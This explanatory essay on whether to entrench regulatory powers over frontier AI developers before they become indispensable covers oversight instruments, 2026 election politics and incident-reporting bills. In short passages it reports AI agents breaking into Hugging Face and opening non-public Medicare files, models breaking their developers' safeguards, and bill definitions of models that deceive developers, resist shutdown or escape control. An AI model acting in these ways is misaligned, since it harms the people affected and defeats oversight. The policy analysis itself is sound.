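# Entrenching Regulatory Authority over AI before Developers Become Economically Indispensable

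## What it means to entrench AI oversight

Entrenching AI oversight means giving public authorities power over the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and making that power hard for later governments or the companies themselves to take away. Supporters expect that jobs, investment, tax revenue and public services will come to depend on a few developers. They argue that legislatures will then hesitate to restrict those developers, so the powers should exist beforehand. Critics reply that lawmakers who write rules early will write bad ones, and that bad rules do more harm when they are hard to repeal.

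The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, though the exact definition varies by law. Entrenchment means making a law or institution harder to undo than ordinary legislation, either because legal rules protect it or because undoing it would be politically difficult.

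### Four instruments and how each comes undone

The weakest form of oversight is the voluntary commitment. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release and share information about risks. No legislature voted on those promises, and no agency received the power to enforce them. A consumer-protection authority might pursue a company for deceiving the public about its practices, but that is a narrower wrong than breaking the commitment. A company can end such a commitment by announcing that it has done so, or by quietly stopping. A public appeal binds even less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports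 that the company released two new variants of Claude on 9 November. The appeal and the release may be consistent, since he asked for slower progress and not for a halt, but no outside authority has the job of deciding whether they are.

An executive order is an instruction from a president to the departments under him, and he or a successor can revoke it by signing another. In Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report on their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The Commerce Department had by then proposed, but not finished, a rule that would have given the reporting duties a firmer legal basis. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by California's governor,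 listed the order as "since-rescinded" that June.

An agency rule lasts longer. Under delegated rulemaking, the legislature gives an agency the power to write rules that have the force of law. In the United States, the agency normally has to publish a draft, take comments, respond to the serious ones and issue a final text. To withdraw the rule, it has to repeat these steps and give reasons that will survive in court. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court held that the Reagan administration had not properly explained why it was dropping a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts. Congress can cancel recent rules more quickly, by simple majorities with the president's signature.

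Much of federal AI policy relies on export controls, which fall largely outside this procedure, so the Commerce Department can issue or drop them quickly. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that on 16 November 2026 the department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres.

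A statute is the hardest of the four to undo because, unless a court strikes it down, only another statute can remove it. Both chambers of Congress have to pass a statute, and the president has to sign it unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. These requirements make a statute slow to pass and hard to repeal. State statutes are less secure because Congress can override them without the state's consent. The European Union's equivalent is the regulation, which changes only if the European Commission proposes a change and the European Parliament and member governments approve it.

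A government can also make a statute ineffective without repealing it, by declining to fund the agency that enforces it, fill the agency's posts or bring cases.

### Legal and political entrenchment

Legal entrenchment is a rule that forbids or hinders a law's repeal. Germany's constitution protects a few principles, including human dignity, from any amendment. California's constitution has a milder version, under which the legislature cannot change a statute passed by ballot without voters' approval, unless the statute allows it. The US Congress cannot entrench its own ordinary laws this way, because one Congress cannot forbid the next to repeal them.

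Political entrenchment makes a policy difficult to repeal, even though repeal remains legal. The standard American example is Social Security, the federal pension programme. Congress could abolish it by ordinary statute, but tens of millions of people receive monthly payments from it, and few politicians want to lose their votes at the next election. Bommasani and colleagues make a related point about technology policy. They argue that early design and governance choices can create "enduring path dependencies", with the early internet as their main case. In a path dependency, an early choice makes later alternatives steadily harder to adopt.

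The same mechanism can entrench a decision to leave an industry alone, as investors, customers and public agencies make plans that depend on it. The worry about indispensable AI developers is that their freedom from oversight will become entrenched in this way, making it too politically difficult to end.

A standing power is authority that a statute has already granted, so a regulator can use it without a new vote. The US aviation regulator used such a power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. An equivalent power for AI has so far only been proposed. In November 2026 the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, one of several demands that Lau and colleagues record.

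A trigger is the measurable condition that brings a model or firm under a duty or power. California's frontier law, for instance, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a total known as training compute. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want lawmakers to be able to revise or replace them.

Licensing forbids an activity until a regulator has approved it. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, needs the Commerce Department's approval to sell its H200 chip to a Chinese customer. Licensing records released in November showed that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. The approvals followed a change of policy in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. The government kept the licence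 requirement but changed what it would approve. No US law requires a comparable licence to train or release a model.

Federal law can preempt, or displace, every state law on a subject or only those less strict than the federal law, which lawyers call floor preemption. According to Politico reporting cited by Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan's reworking of a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would take the floor approach to state AI laws.

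Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to favor the interests of the industry it regulates over the public's. The textbook case is the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which allowed no new airlines onto the main national routes from 1938 until deregulation in 1978. This benefited the airlines already flying them.

### What "economically indispensable" would mean

A company is economically indispensable when closing or restricting it would hurt a government so much that the threat to do so is no longer credible. A regulator may have the legal power to order a model off the market, but if the tax office, the hospitals and the big banks all run on that model, and pension funds hold the developer's shares, everyone involved can work out that the regulator will not give the order. The company then negotiates as if the power did not exist. Large banks were in roughly this position in 2008,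 when governments rescued them because they thought letting them fail would be worse.

Size alone does not make a company indispensable. If customers could move their work to a competitor over a weekend, a government could suspend even a very large company without much disruption. A single AI developer may therefore be dispensable even if developers as a group are not. A ministry that could easily go without Claude for a month by using ChatGPT might not be able to go without both.

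The developers have become large. Anthropic's own disclosures, summarised in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, put its run-rate revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) at about $71 billion on 30 September 2026 and about $81 billion a month later. OpenAI's latest figure, $50 billion at the end of November, comes from unnamed people in a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times ran as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said on the record that the figure was already close to $50 billion at the end of September, so the unnamed sources' figure implies almost no growth in two months. The gap between the two firms is also less certain than it looks, because they have historically calculated revenue differently, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50%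 to US$10 billion* (2026) notes.

The developers' spending commitments probably do more than their sales to make them indispensable. Anthropic has disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, about half the total falls due before the end of 2030, and much of the remainder runs to 2045. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to the same Journal report. Chipmakers, cloud companies and their lenders plan around these commitments, so if a regulator shut either developer down, its suppliers might well be the first to call the finance ministry.

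The best available figure for users is second-hand. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), drawing on press accounts, reports that OpenAI told investors ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion users a week. Among businesses, more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months, according to the company's prospectus as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). This is better evidence that many large companies use Anthropic's products than that they depend on them, since $100,000 is a trivial sum for a company of that size.

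Households and governments are acquiring a stake too. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering ever, and closed its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the Associated Press's count in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Counting only outstanding shares gives about $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to 20% of the offering for retail investors. Governments stand to collect revenue as well, because Anthropic expects about $3.8 billion in tax obligations when it settles its employees' stock awards.

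NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* reports that South Korea's main share index fell 5.2% and Japan's fell 2.7% on 4 December, in a technology sell-off caused partly by news of OpenAI's weak sales. If one developer's disappointing quarter can contribute to such a fall, a suspension order presumably could too, and a finance minister would know that.

Still, the definition depends mostly on how long a hospital or a ministry would need to switch to something else, which none of these numbers measures. There are signs that customers can still leave. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that some large customers could cut or stop their spending, and OpenAI's users have recently declined to spend more. On this evidence, a government could probably still absorb the cost of restricting a single frontier developer, but restricting all of them at once already looks very expensive.

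### The law in December 2026

Binding law on frontier developers is recent and patchy. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, which places duties on providers of general-purpose models and heavier ones on providers of the most capable. The European Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026. In the United States, the states have moved first. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law. As recently as June 2025, New York and Illinois were only considering bills (Bommasani et al. 2025). The California and New York laws mainly require developers to disclose and report rather than seek permission. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. Democrats take control of both chambers in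 January 2027, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, but they will be four votes short of ending a Senate debate on their own and well short of overriding a veto. In Britain, the government that won the 2024 election had pledged to regulate frontier development, but a year later the pledge had not become law (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*).

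### The choices facing a designer

A legislature that wants durable oversight of AI faces a series of decisions, and the early ones limit its later options. It must first decide whether to act now or wait for better evidence. If it acts, it must choose which powers to start with. The modest option is a right to information plus incident reporting, a duty to notify an authority of harmful or dangerous events involving an AI system within a set time. The legislature then needs to set thresholds that trigger stronger powers, and decide whether those powers should include licensing before training or release. It must also decide which details to write into the statute and which to leave to the agency. The long histories of atomic energy and broadcasting regulation show how such decisions hold up over time. Congress put atomic energy under a regulator before a nuclear industry existed, and in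 broadcasting, licence-holders' duties to the public weakened over the decades.

An agency with good powers still needs money, and leaders whom a president cannot dismiss for doing their jobs. A rule that limits dismissal to stated causes is called removal protection. Entrenching oversight also raises the questions of which devices make a law hard to repeal, whether to add a sunset clause, under which the law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and whether a treaty can hold governments to what they have enacted. Durability makes capture more dangerous, because a regulator that nobody can remove may end up working for the companies it oversees. Opponents are already trying to weaken the first AI laws, and the record of those laws so far is the closest thing to a direct test of these choices.

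## Whether to act early or wait

The case for acting early rests on bargaining power. To make a developer run a safety test or postpone a release, a government must be able to threaten a penalty worse than complying, and that threat weakens as the developer becomes indispensable. Growth also gives the developer money for lobbying, and customers, suppliers and employees with their own reasons to oppose restrictions. If a legislature waits, it may therefore lack the votes to create regulatory powers, or the government may be afraid to use them.

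Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, explains why American agencies tend not to regulate new technologies early. At first, an agency lacks the facts to estimate a rule's costs and benefits or to defend it in court, so it puts the rule off. Companies can lengthen the delay by submitting large numbers of comments. Meanwhile, the industry gains allies and the public gets used to the product. Wansley's main examples are fracking and e-cigarettes, neither of which had a powerful lobby at first. He concedes that he cannot prove the general pattern, and e-cigarettes now fit it less well. Two months after his article appeared, the Food and Drug Administration extended its tobacco powers to e-cigarettes. It later refused most applications to sell them, although unauthorised ones remained easy to buy.

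### Growing too big to ban

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes companies for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan, and which try to grow "too big to ban" before regulators respond. Its main example is Uber. Most large American cities restricted who could run a taxi, and Uber launched even though its service looked illegal, or close to it, in many of them. It cut fares so far that it sometimes lost money on rides, but the low fares won it customers who would complain if a politician took the service away.

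Pollman and Barry describe how this worked in Virginia, where the motor vehicles department ordered Uber to stop operating. Uber sent its Virginia users the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds of them emailed him within days. The company also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. Several weeks later the state gave Uber a temporary permit. In New York, where Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to cap Uber's growth, the company added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed users a 25-minute wait for a car. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan.

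New York's city council did impose a cap in 2018, even though Uber was far bigger in the city than it had been in 2015, because congestion and drivers' falling incomes had changed the politics. Other companies never grew big enough to be safe. Napster, the music-sharing service, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, both went bankrupt after courts ruled against them.

Companies can also take a regulatory dispute to a level of government more favorable to them. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, by Collier, Dubal and Carter, traces Uber's disputes through cities, state legislatures and courts. In 2017, for example, the Texas legislature overrode rules in Austin that had led Uber to leave the city. The AI industry is using a similar strategy in campaigning for Congress to preempt state laws.

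*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), however, argues that companies that break old rules can create openings for democratic feedback. On that view, the Virginians who emailed their motor vehicles department were telling the state that its taxi law was out of date, and the state was right to give way.

### The case for waiting

The British historian of science David Collingridge described a dilemma in regulating new technology. Early on, nobody knows enough about its harms to write good rules, and by the time people do, powerful interests have formed around it. Those who want to wait think the early ignorance is the bigger danger.

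*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives an example from AI. Early proposals identified frontier models by characteristics such as training compute. Developers then began producing reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to additional training after the main run. Ball writes that many of the thresholds would have missed these models, though they were plainly at the frontier. A fixed threshold also covers more models each year as the technology advances, and eventually reaches small firms that cannot afford to comply. Ball would rather regulate the companies than the models.

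A second worry is that early regulation may burden new companies more than established ones. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin* cites a 1981 study, *Clean Coal/Dirty Air*, of how producers of high-sulphur coal shaped environmental standards to keep out cleaner competitors. The economist Robert Crandall used the term "new source bias" for regulators' general tendency to exempt existing firms and hold newcomers to strict standards. If a new AI company has to get permission before it can compete, the delay may protect OpenAI and Anthropic from new rivals.

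Ball expects pressure from outside the industry too. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies stand to lose business to AI, and a single powerful regulator would give them one place to lobby. They might, for instance, ask it to require that a licensed professional review AI output that competes with their own work. He also doubts that Congress would pay for a good regulator. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau has had support from both parties but, by his account, still lacks the money to do its job.

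The last argument is about learning. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, prefers "soft law", informal standards and guidance that governments and companies can revise as they go. He thinks legislatures and agencies are too slow and overloaded to do better. Soft law can adapt faster than a statute, but companies can abandon it just as quickly, which is a serious weakness if their bargaining power is growing.

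Ball himself proposes acting now, but without a central regulator. A legislature would set up a commission to license several competing private bodies. A developer could choose one, meet its safety and security standards, and submit to annual audits. In return, people harmed by users' misuse of its models could not sue the developer in tort, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private body did its job negligently, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose that protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid lax bodies.

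This design partly avoids the problem of indispensability. A government could withdraw a developer's legal protection without switching off a model that hospitals use, so this threat would stay credible for longer than the threat of a shutdown. But joining is voluntary and the commission would have no general power to make rules, so it could do little about a developer that preferred to risk lawsuits without the protection.

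Wansley proposes a compromise that responds to both halves of Collingridge's dilemma. An agency would impose a temporary moratorium on a risky technology while it ran controlled experiments, and would then have to issue a rule or lift the moratorium. The pause would stop the industry from entrenching itself while the agency learned. But Wansley accepts that randomised experiments may be impossible or unethical for catastrophic risks, which most worry many advocates of frontier regulation.

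### Does leverage only fall?

The historical evidence for acting early is weaker than the argument requires. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which reviews about forty years of mainly environmental and safety regulation, finds that control often came late and then caught up. Campaigners tended to lose at first but did better later, because the harm had become harder to deny and engineers had made the remedies cheaper. For example, coal-fired power supplied about half of America's electricity in 2004 and was about as indispensable as an industry can be. Yet tighter controls cut the estimated number of deaths it caused each year through respiratory illness from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010.

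AI may be harder to manage, since the same article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the risks that societies have managed worst, and general-purpose AI fits that description well.

American politics in 2026 provided a more direct test, because developers were larger than ever and AI investors were spending heavily on congressional elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), wanted light federal regulation. Its donors included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, backed candidates who wanted more oversight. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million raised by one of Public First's groups.

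NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 won. The difference in win rates may overstate the lighter approach's success, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him while Public First spent $15 million for him, so it is hard to argue that industry money simply bought the result.

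After the primaries both networks mostly withdrew. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept of spending up to late October, which found that $50.7 million went on primaries and only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. One exception was South Carolina, where a super PAC close to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). Some winning candidates also disappointed the donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed.

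Public opinion had hardened against AI during the year, amid AI-enabled hacking and cases in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke their developers' safeguards. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin report that 23% of voters in the same poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Uber's tactic in Virginia depended on customers who liked the company enough to fight for it. AI developers have far more users than Uber had then, but so far few seem inclined to write angry emails on the developers' behalf.

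The election is poor evidence that voters want a frontier regulator, though. Voters ranked the economy and fuel prices higher. The Straits Times' *US midterms* also cites anger over the war in Iran and the usual losses of a president's party at midterms. Much of the hostility was to data centres. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo, reports that voters approved 40 of 41 local measures against them. In the researchers' own survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment and only 13% a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Better evidence of support for regulation comes from a Gallup poll of September 2025, cited in Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025), in which 80% of American adults wanted government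 safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. The poll gives little indication of how many people would change their vote over the issue.

Texas came closest to testing the premise. It accounts for roughly a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due by 2030, according to an estimate in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Governor Greg Abbott had promoted the state as the future centre of AI development, but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. He lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium. Both candidates therefore opposed new data centres even though the state had a great deal of investment to lose. But refusing to permit an unbuilt data centre is much easier than withdrawing a model that a hospital already uses, and no American politician has yet had to defend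 such a withdrawal.

The developers' own behaviour is harder to interpret. On 30 November Amodei published an outline for federal legislation. According to Common Dreams' summary, the outline would require risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, and would let the government block models it considers unsafe. Amodei also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. A company that thought regulators couldn't constrain it would have little reason to offer so much. However, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, replied that Anthropic had so far supported exactly one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft, would have preempted some state laws and barred the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm.

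Delay can hurt the industry too. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom warned at a panel in May that preempting state AI laws gets harder the longer Congress waits, because the states keep passing different ones (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). The Senate had already rejected a broad preemption proposal by 99 votes to 1.

The events of 2026 suggest that the declining-leverage argument conflates the economic harm of restricting developers with politicians' willingness to restrict them, which can have opposite effects on regulators' leverage. Restrictions probably became more harmful during the year, but politicians also became more willing to impose them. Early action looks urgent only if the growing harm is likely to outweigh the growing willingness.

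### Waiting for a disaster

Accidents have often helped governments regain power over mature industries. Congress had argued about oil-spill legislation for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. The oil industry was already well established and indispensable, but the spill made the harm visible and opposition to new rules embarrassing. Drug disasters had led to new laws in much the same way.

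Anyone who relies on this pattern has to accept the harm done by the disaster that prompts the law. A new law does nothing for the people already harmed, and legislators who write it in a hurry may concentrate on preventing the last accident. The opportunity to regulate can also pass. Congress tightened bank regulation in 2010 after the financial crisis, then loosened it for mid-sized banks in 2018. The most serious objection comes from *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which counts late control as a success only where the damage does not involve sudden collapse or become irreversible. That condition more or less held for oil tankers, but people who fear that an advanced AI system could escape human control do not expect it to hold for AI. The incidents of 2026 were warnings that did comparatively little harm, and a legislature cannot count on the next one being as mild.

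### A worked comparison

A simple calculation shows where the two camps disagree. Suppose the value of a law is its chance of passage times its quality times its chance of survival, where quality runs from 0 for a useless law to 1 for an ideal one. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Choice | Chance of passage | Quality | Chance of survival | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
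| Act early | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.090 |
| Wait | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.096 |
| Wait, if passage becomes harder | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.064 |

The first two rows show the results if most of the critics' claims are true, so that the early law is much worse and is less likely to last because its mistakes give opponents something to attack. Waiting is then slightly better. If the chance of passing a law later falls from 0.15 to 0.10, acting early is much better. The two options are equal when that chance is 0.090 divided by 0.64, or about 0.14.

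The first two rows are so close that a small change in any of the estimates could reverse their order. People can most reasonably disagree about the later chance of passage. Moving the later law's quality from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the value of waiting only from 0.084 to 0.108. But someone who thinks developers will soon be impossible to regulate might put the later chance of passage at 0.05, while someone impressed by the midterms might put it at 0.40. The value of waiting would then be 0.032 or 0.256, so the choice will usually depend on this estimate.

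The calculation leaves out any harm that occurs while the legislature waits, which favours acting early. It also assumes a single attempt, although a legislature that fails now can try again. If failure did not damage the later chance, trying early and then retrying would be worth 0.090 plus 0.70 times 0.096, or about 0.157, well above the value of waiting. But a law can also do more harm than good. If the early law has a quality of −0.2, its value becomes −0.036, and a better chance of survival lowers that value further. Someone who expects early rules to be harmful, and not just clumsy, should therefore oppose entrenching them regardless of how leverage changes.

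### Signs that the window is closing or reopening

The new Congress will soon make that later chance of passage easier to estimate. Some signs favor regulation. Two architects of state AI laws, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, are about to enter the House. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members have joined a cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose leaders plan to help write bills. The states may move even faster, since Democrats won full control of six more.

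However, some incoming committee leaders are reportedly lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Leading the Future's spokesman has also pointed to the Senate's 60-vote hurdle. Because it takes far fewer senators to block a bill than to pass one, a network that struggles to elect its allies may still have enough of them to stop legislation.

Economic dependence is beginning to show in politics as well. In late October, House progressives introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the boom collapses. Nobody had proposed a bailout, but lawmakers would be unlikely to rule one out if they thought the country could easily do without these companies. Days after the midterms, President Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad, which suggests that his administration badly wants the investment at home.

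Bullock has proposed a quick test of the developers' intentions. Congress would draft the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes, and Anthropic would say publicly whether it supports the bill.

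## Starting with information and incident-reporting powers

A government can still enforce a duty to report after a developer becomes indispensable, because it can fine the developer for a late report without shutting anything down. A reporting system also costs little to run, since a small office can receive reports, whereas judging which models are safe to release takes a large office with expert staff.

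Such duties are also hard to oppose in public. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, said both the big developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes one such endorsement. But a Utah bill requiring public safety plans and 15-day incident reports met opposition after clearing a state House committee without dissent in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it died in the state Senate after the Trump administration declared itself "categorically opposed". The administration dislikes state AI laws in general, so it may have objected more to a state regulating AI than to the bill's requirements.

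The third reason is that regulators need facts to write later rules. Bommasani and colleagues recommend adverse event reporting because even well-designed safety policies will miss some harms, which regulators then have to learn about once AI systems are in use. Agencies could deal with some of those harms under their existing powers, and reports of the others would show which powers they lack.

### A federal duty that depended on one signature

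The first American reporting duty for frontier developers relied on an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information from companies to assess industries that matter to national defence. Executive Order 14110 used that power to require developers to report on their training runs, their safety tests and how they protected their model weights, the numerical parameters a model learns in training. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

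The Commerce Department began demanding reports from AI developers in early 2024 under President Biden's executive order on AI, and that September it proposed a rule to make them quarterly. The reporting requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. The revocation left the order's legal basis, the Defense Production Act of 1950, in place, so a later president could issue a similar order as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

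### What a reporting law has to settle

The most detailed federal attempt to replace that duty is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. The bill would require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents. Larger developers would also send the government a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Internal use matters because a company may use a model itself long before it sells access.

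The definition of an incident decides how much the government hears. The bill lists four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and points to a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The bill covers some near misses, since a developer could lose control of a model, or catch it in a deception, without anyone being hurt. California's law has a similar list but counts a theft of weights or a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

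Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would go further. Its reportable events include attempts to resist shutdown and evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. A developer could discover such evidence even if nothing had gone wrong.

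Exemptions for testing can exclude serious incidents. Moran and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a separate AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems offered to third parties. The breach began inside a structured test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill may not cover the incident that prompted it.

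Legislators also have to choose who receives the reports and who else may see them. California sends them to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York to a new office in its financial regulator. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive copies. Only officials who needed to know would see a report. Congress would get an anonymised annual summary, starting by January 2028. In a July release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin said the breakout from OpenAI's test was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Under the bill, though, the public might have learned of it only as an anonymised statistic. There is a decent argument for the secrecy, since companies disclose more when rivals and attackers can't read their reports, but it also puts much less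 public pressure on them.

A regulator that can only receive reports depends on the companies' honesty. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses or gives misleading answers, and it has issued its first binding requests for information. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes no comparably general power to demand documents. The bill relies more on outside auditors.

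It would require two kinds of audit. A large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework, though it could pass this audit with a weak framework. The very largest developers would also retain a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their frameworks were good enough, and this organisation would report to the government at least every six months.

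Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for giving auditors deep access, because many important details are legitimately secret and publication therefore cannot settle whether a company is telling the truth. They grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. The lowest level matches the best current practice. Only the highest could rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. They also warn that auditing could turn into a checkbox exercise. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. This deadline makes the warning more pressing, because a company that has to find an auditor within weeks will probably not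 choose carefully.

Employees can report what a company's managers and auditors miss. California bars retaliation against staff who work on serious risks, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the federal bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Employees could report incidents through the bill's public channel, but the Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports and could ignore all others.

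Penalties vary widely. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, about six and a half minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its October run-rate. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. The FRONTIER Act would also start at $1 million but count each day as a new violation, so a report 37 days late could cost $37 million. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for the largest developers is in the billions.

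### The duties side by side

The state laws closely resemble one another, differing mainly in deadlines and audits. Tam writes in *United States* that Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. According to a Politico account cited by Lau and colleagues, Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

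| Law or bill | Status | Incident reports | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No audit duty |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours from reasonable belief | No audit duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Required | Annual audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Commission can evaluate models or appoint experts to do so |
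| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bill | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours to law enforcement if life is in imminent danger | Annual audit; assessment at least every six months for the largest developers |
| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 revision | Proposed changes | Wider than in July | Adds audits of recursive self-improvement |

### Eighty-four days

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. If a law had required the company to report within 15 days, the deadline would have depended on whether those days were counted from the event or from when OpenAI learned of it.

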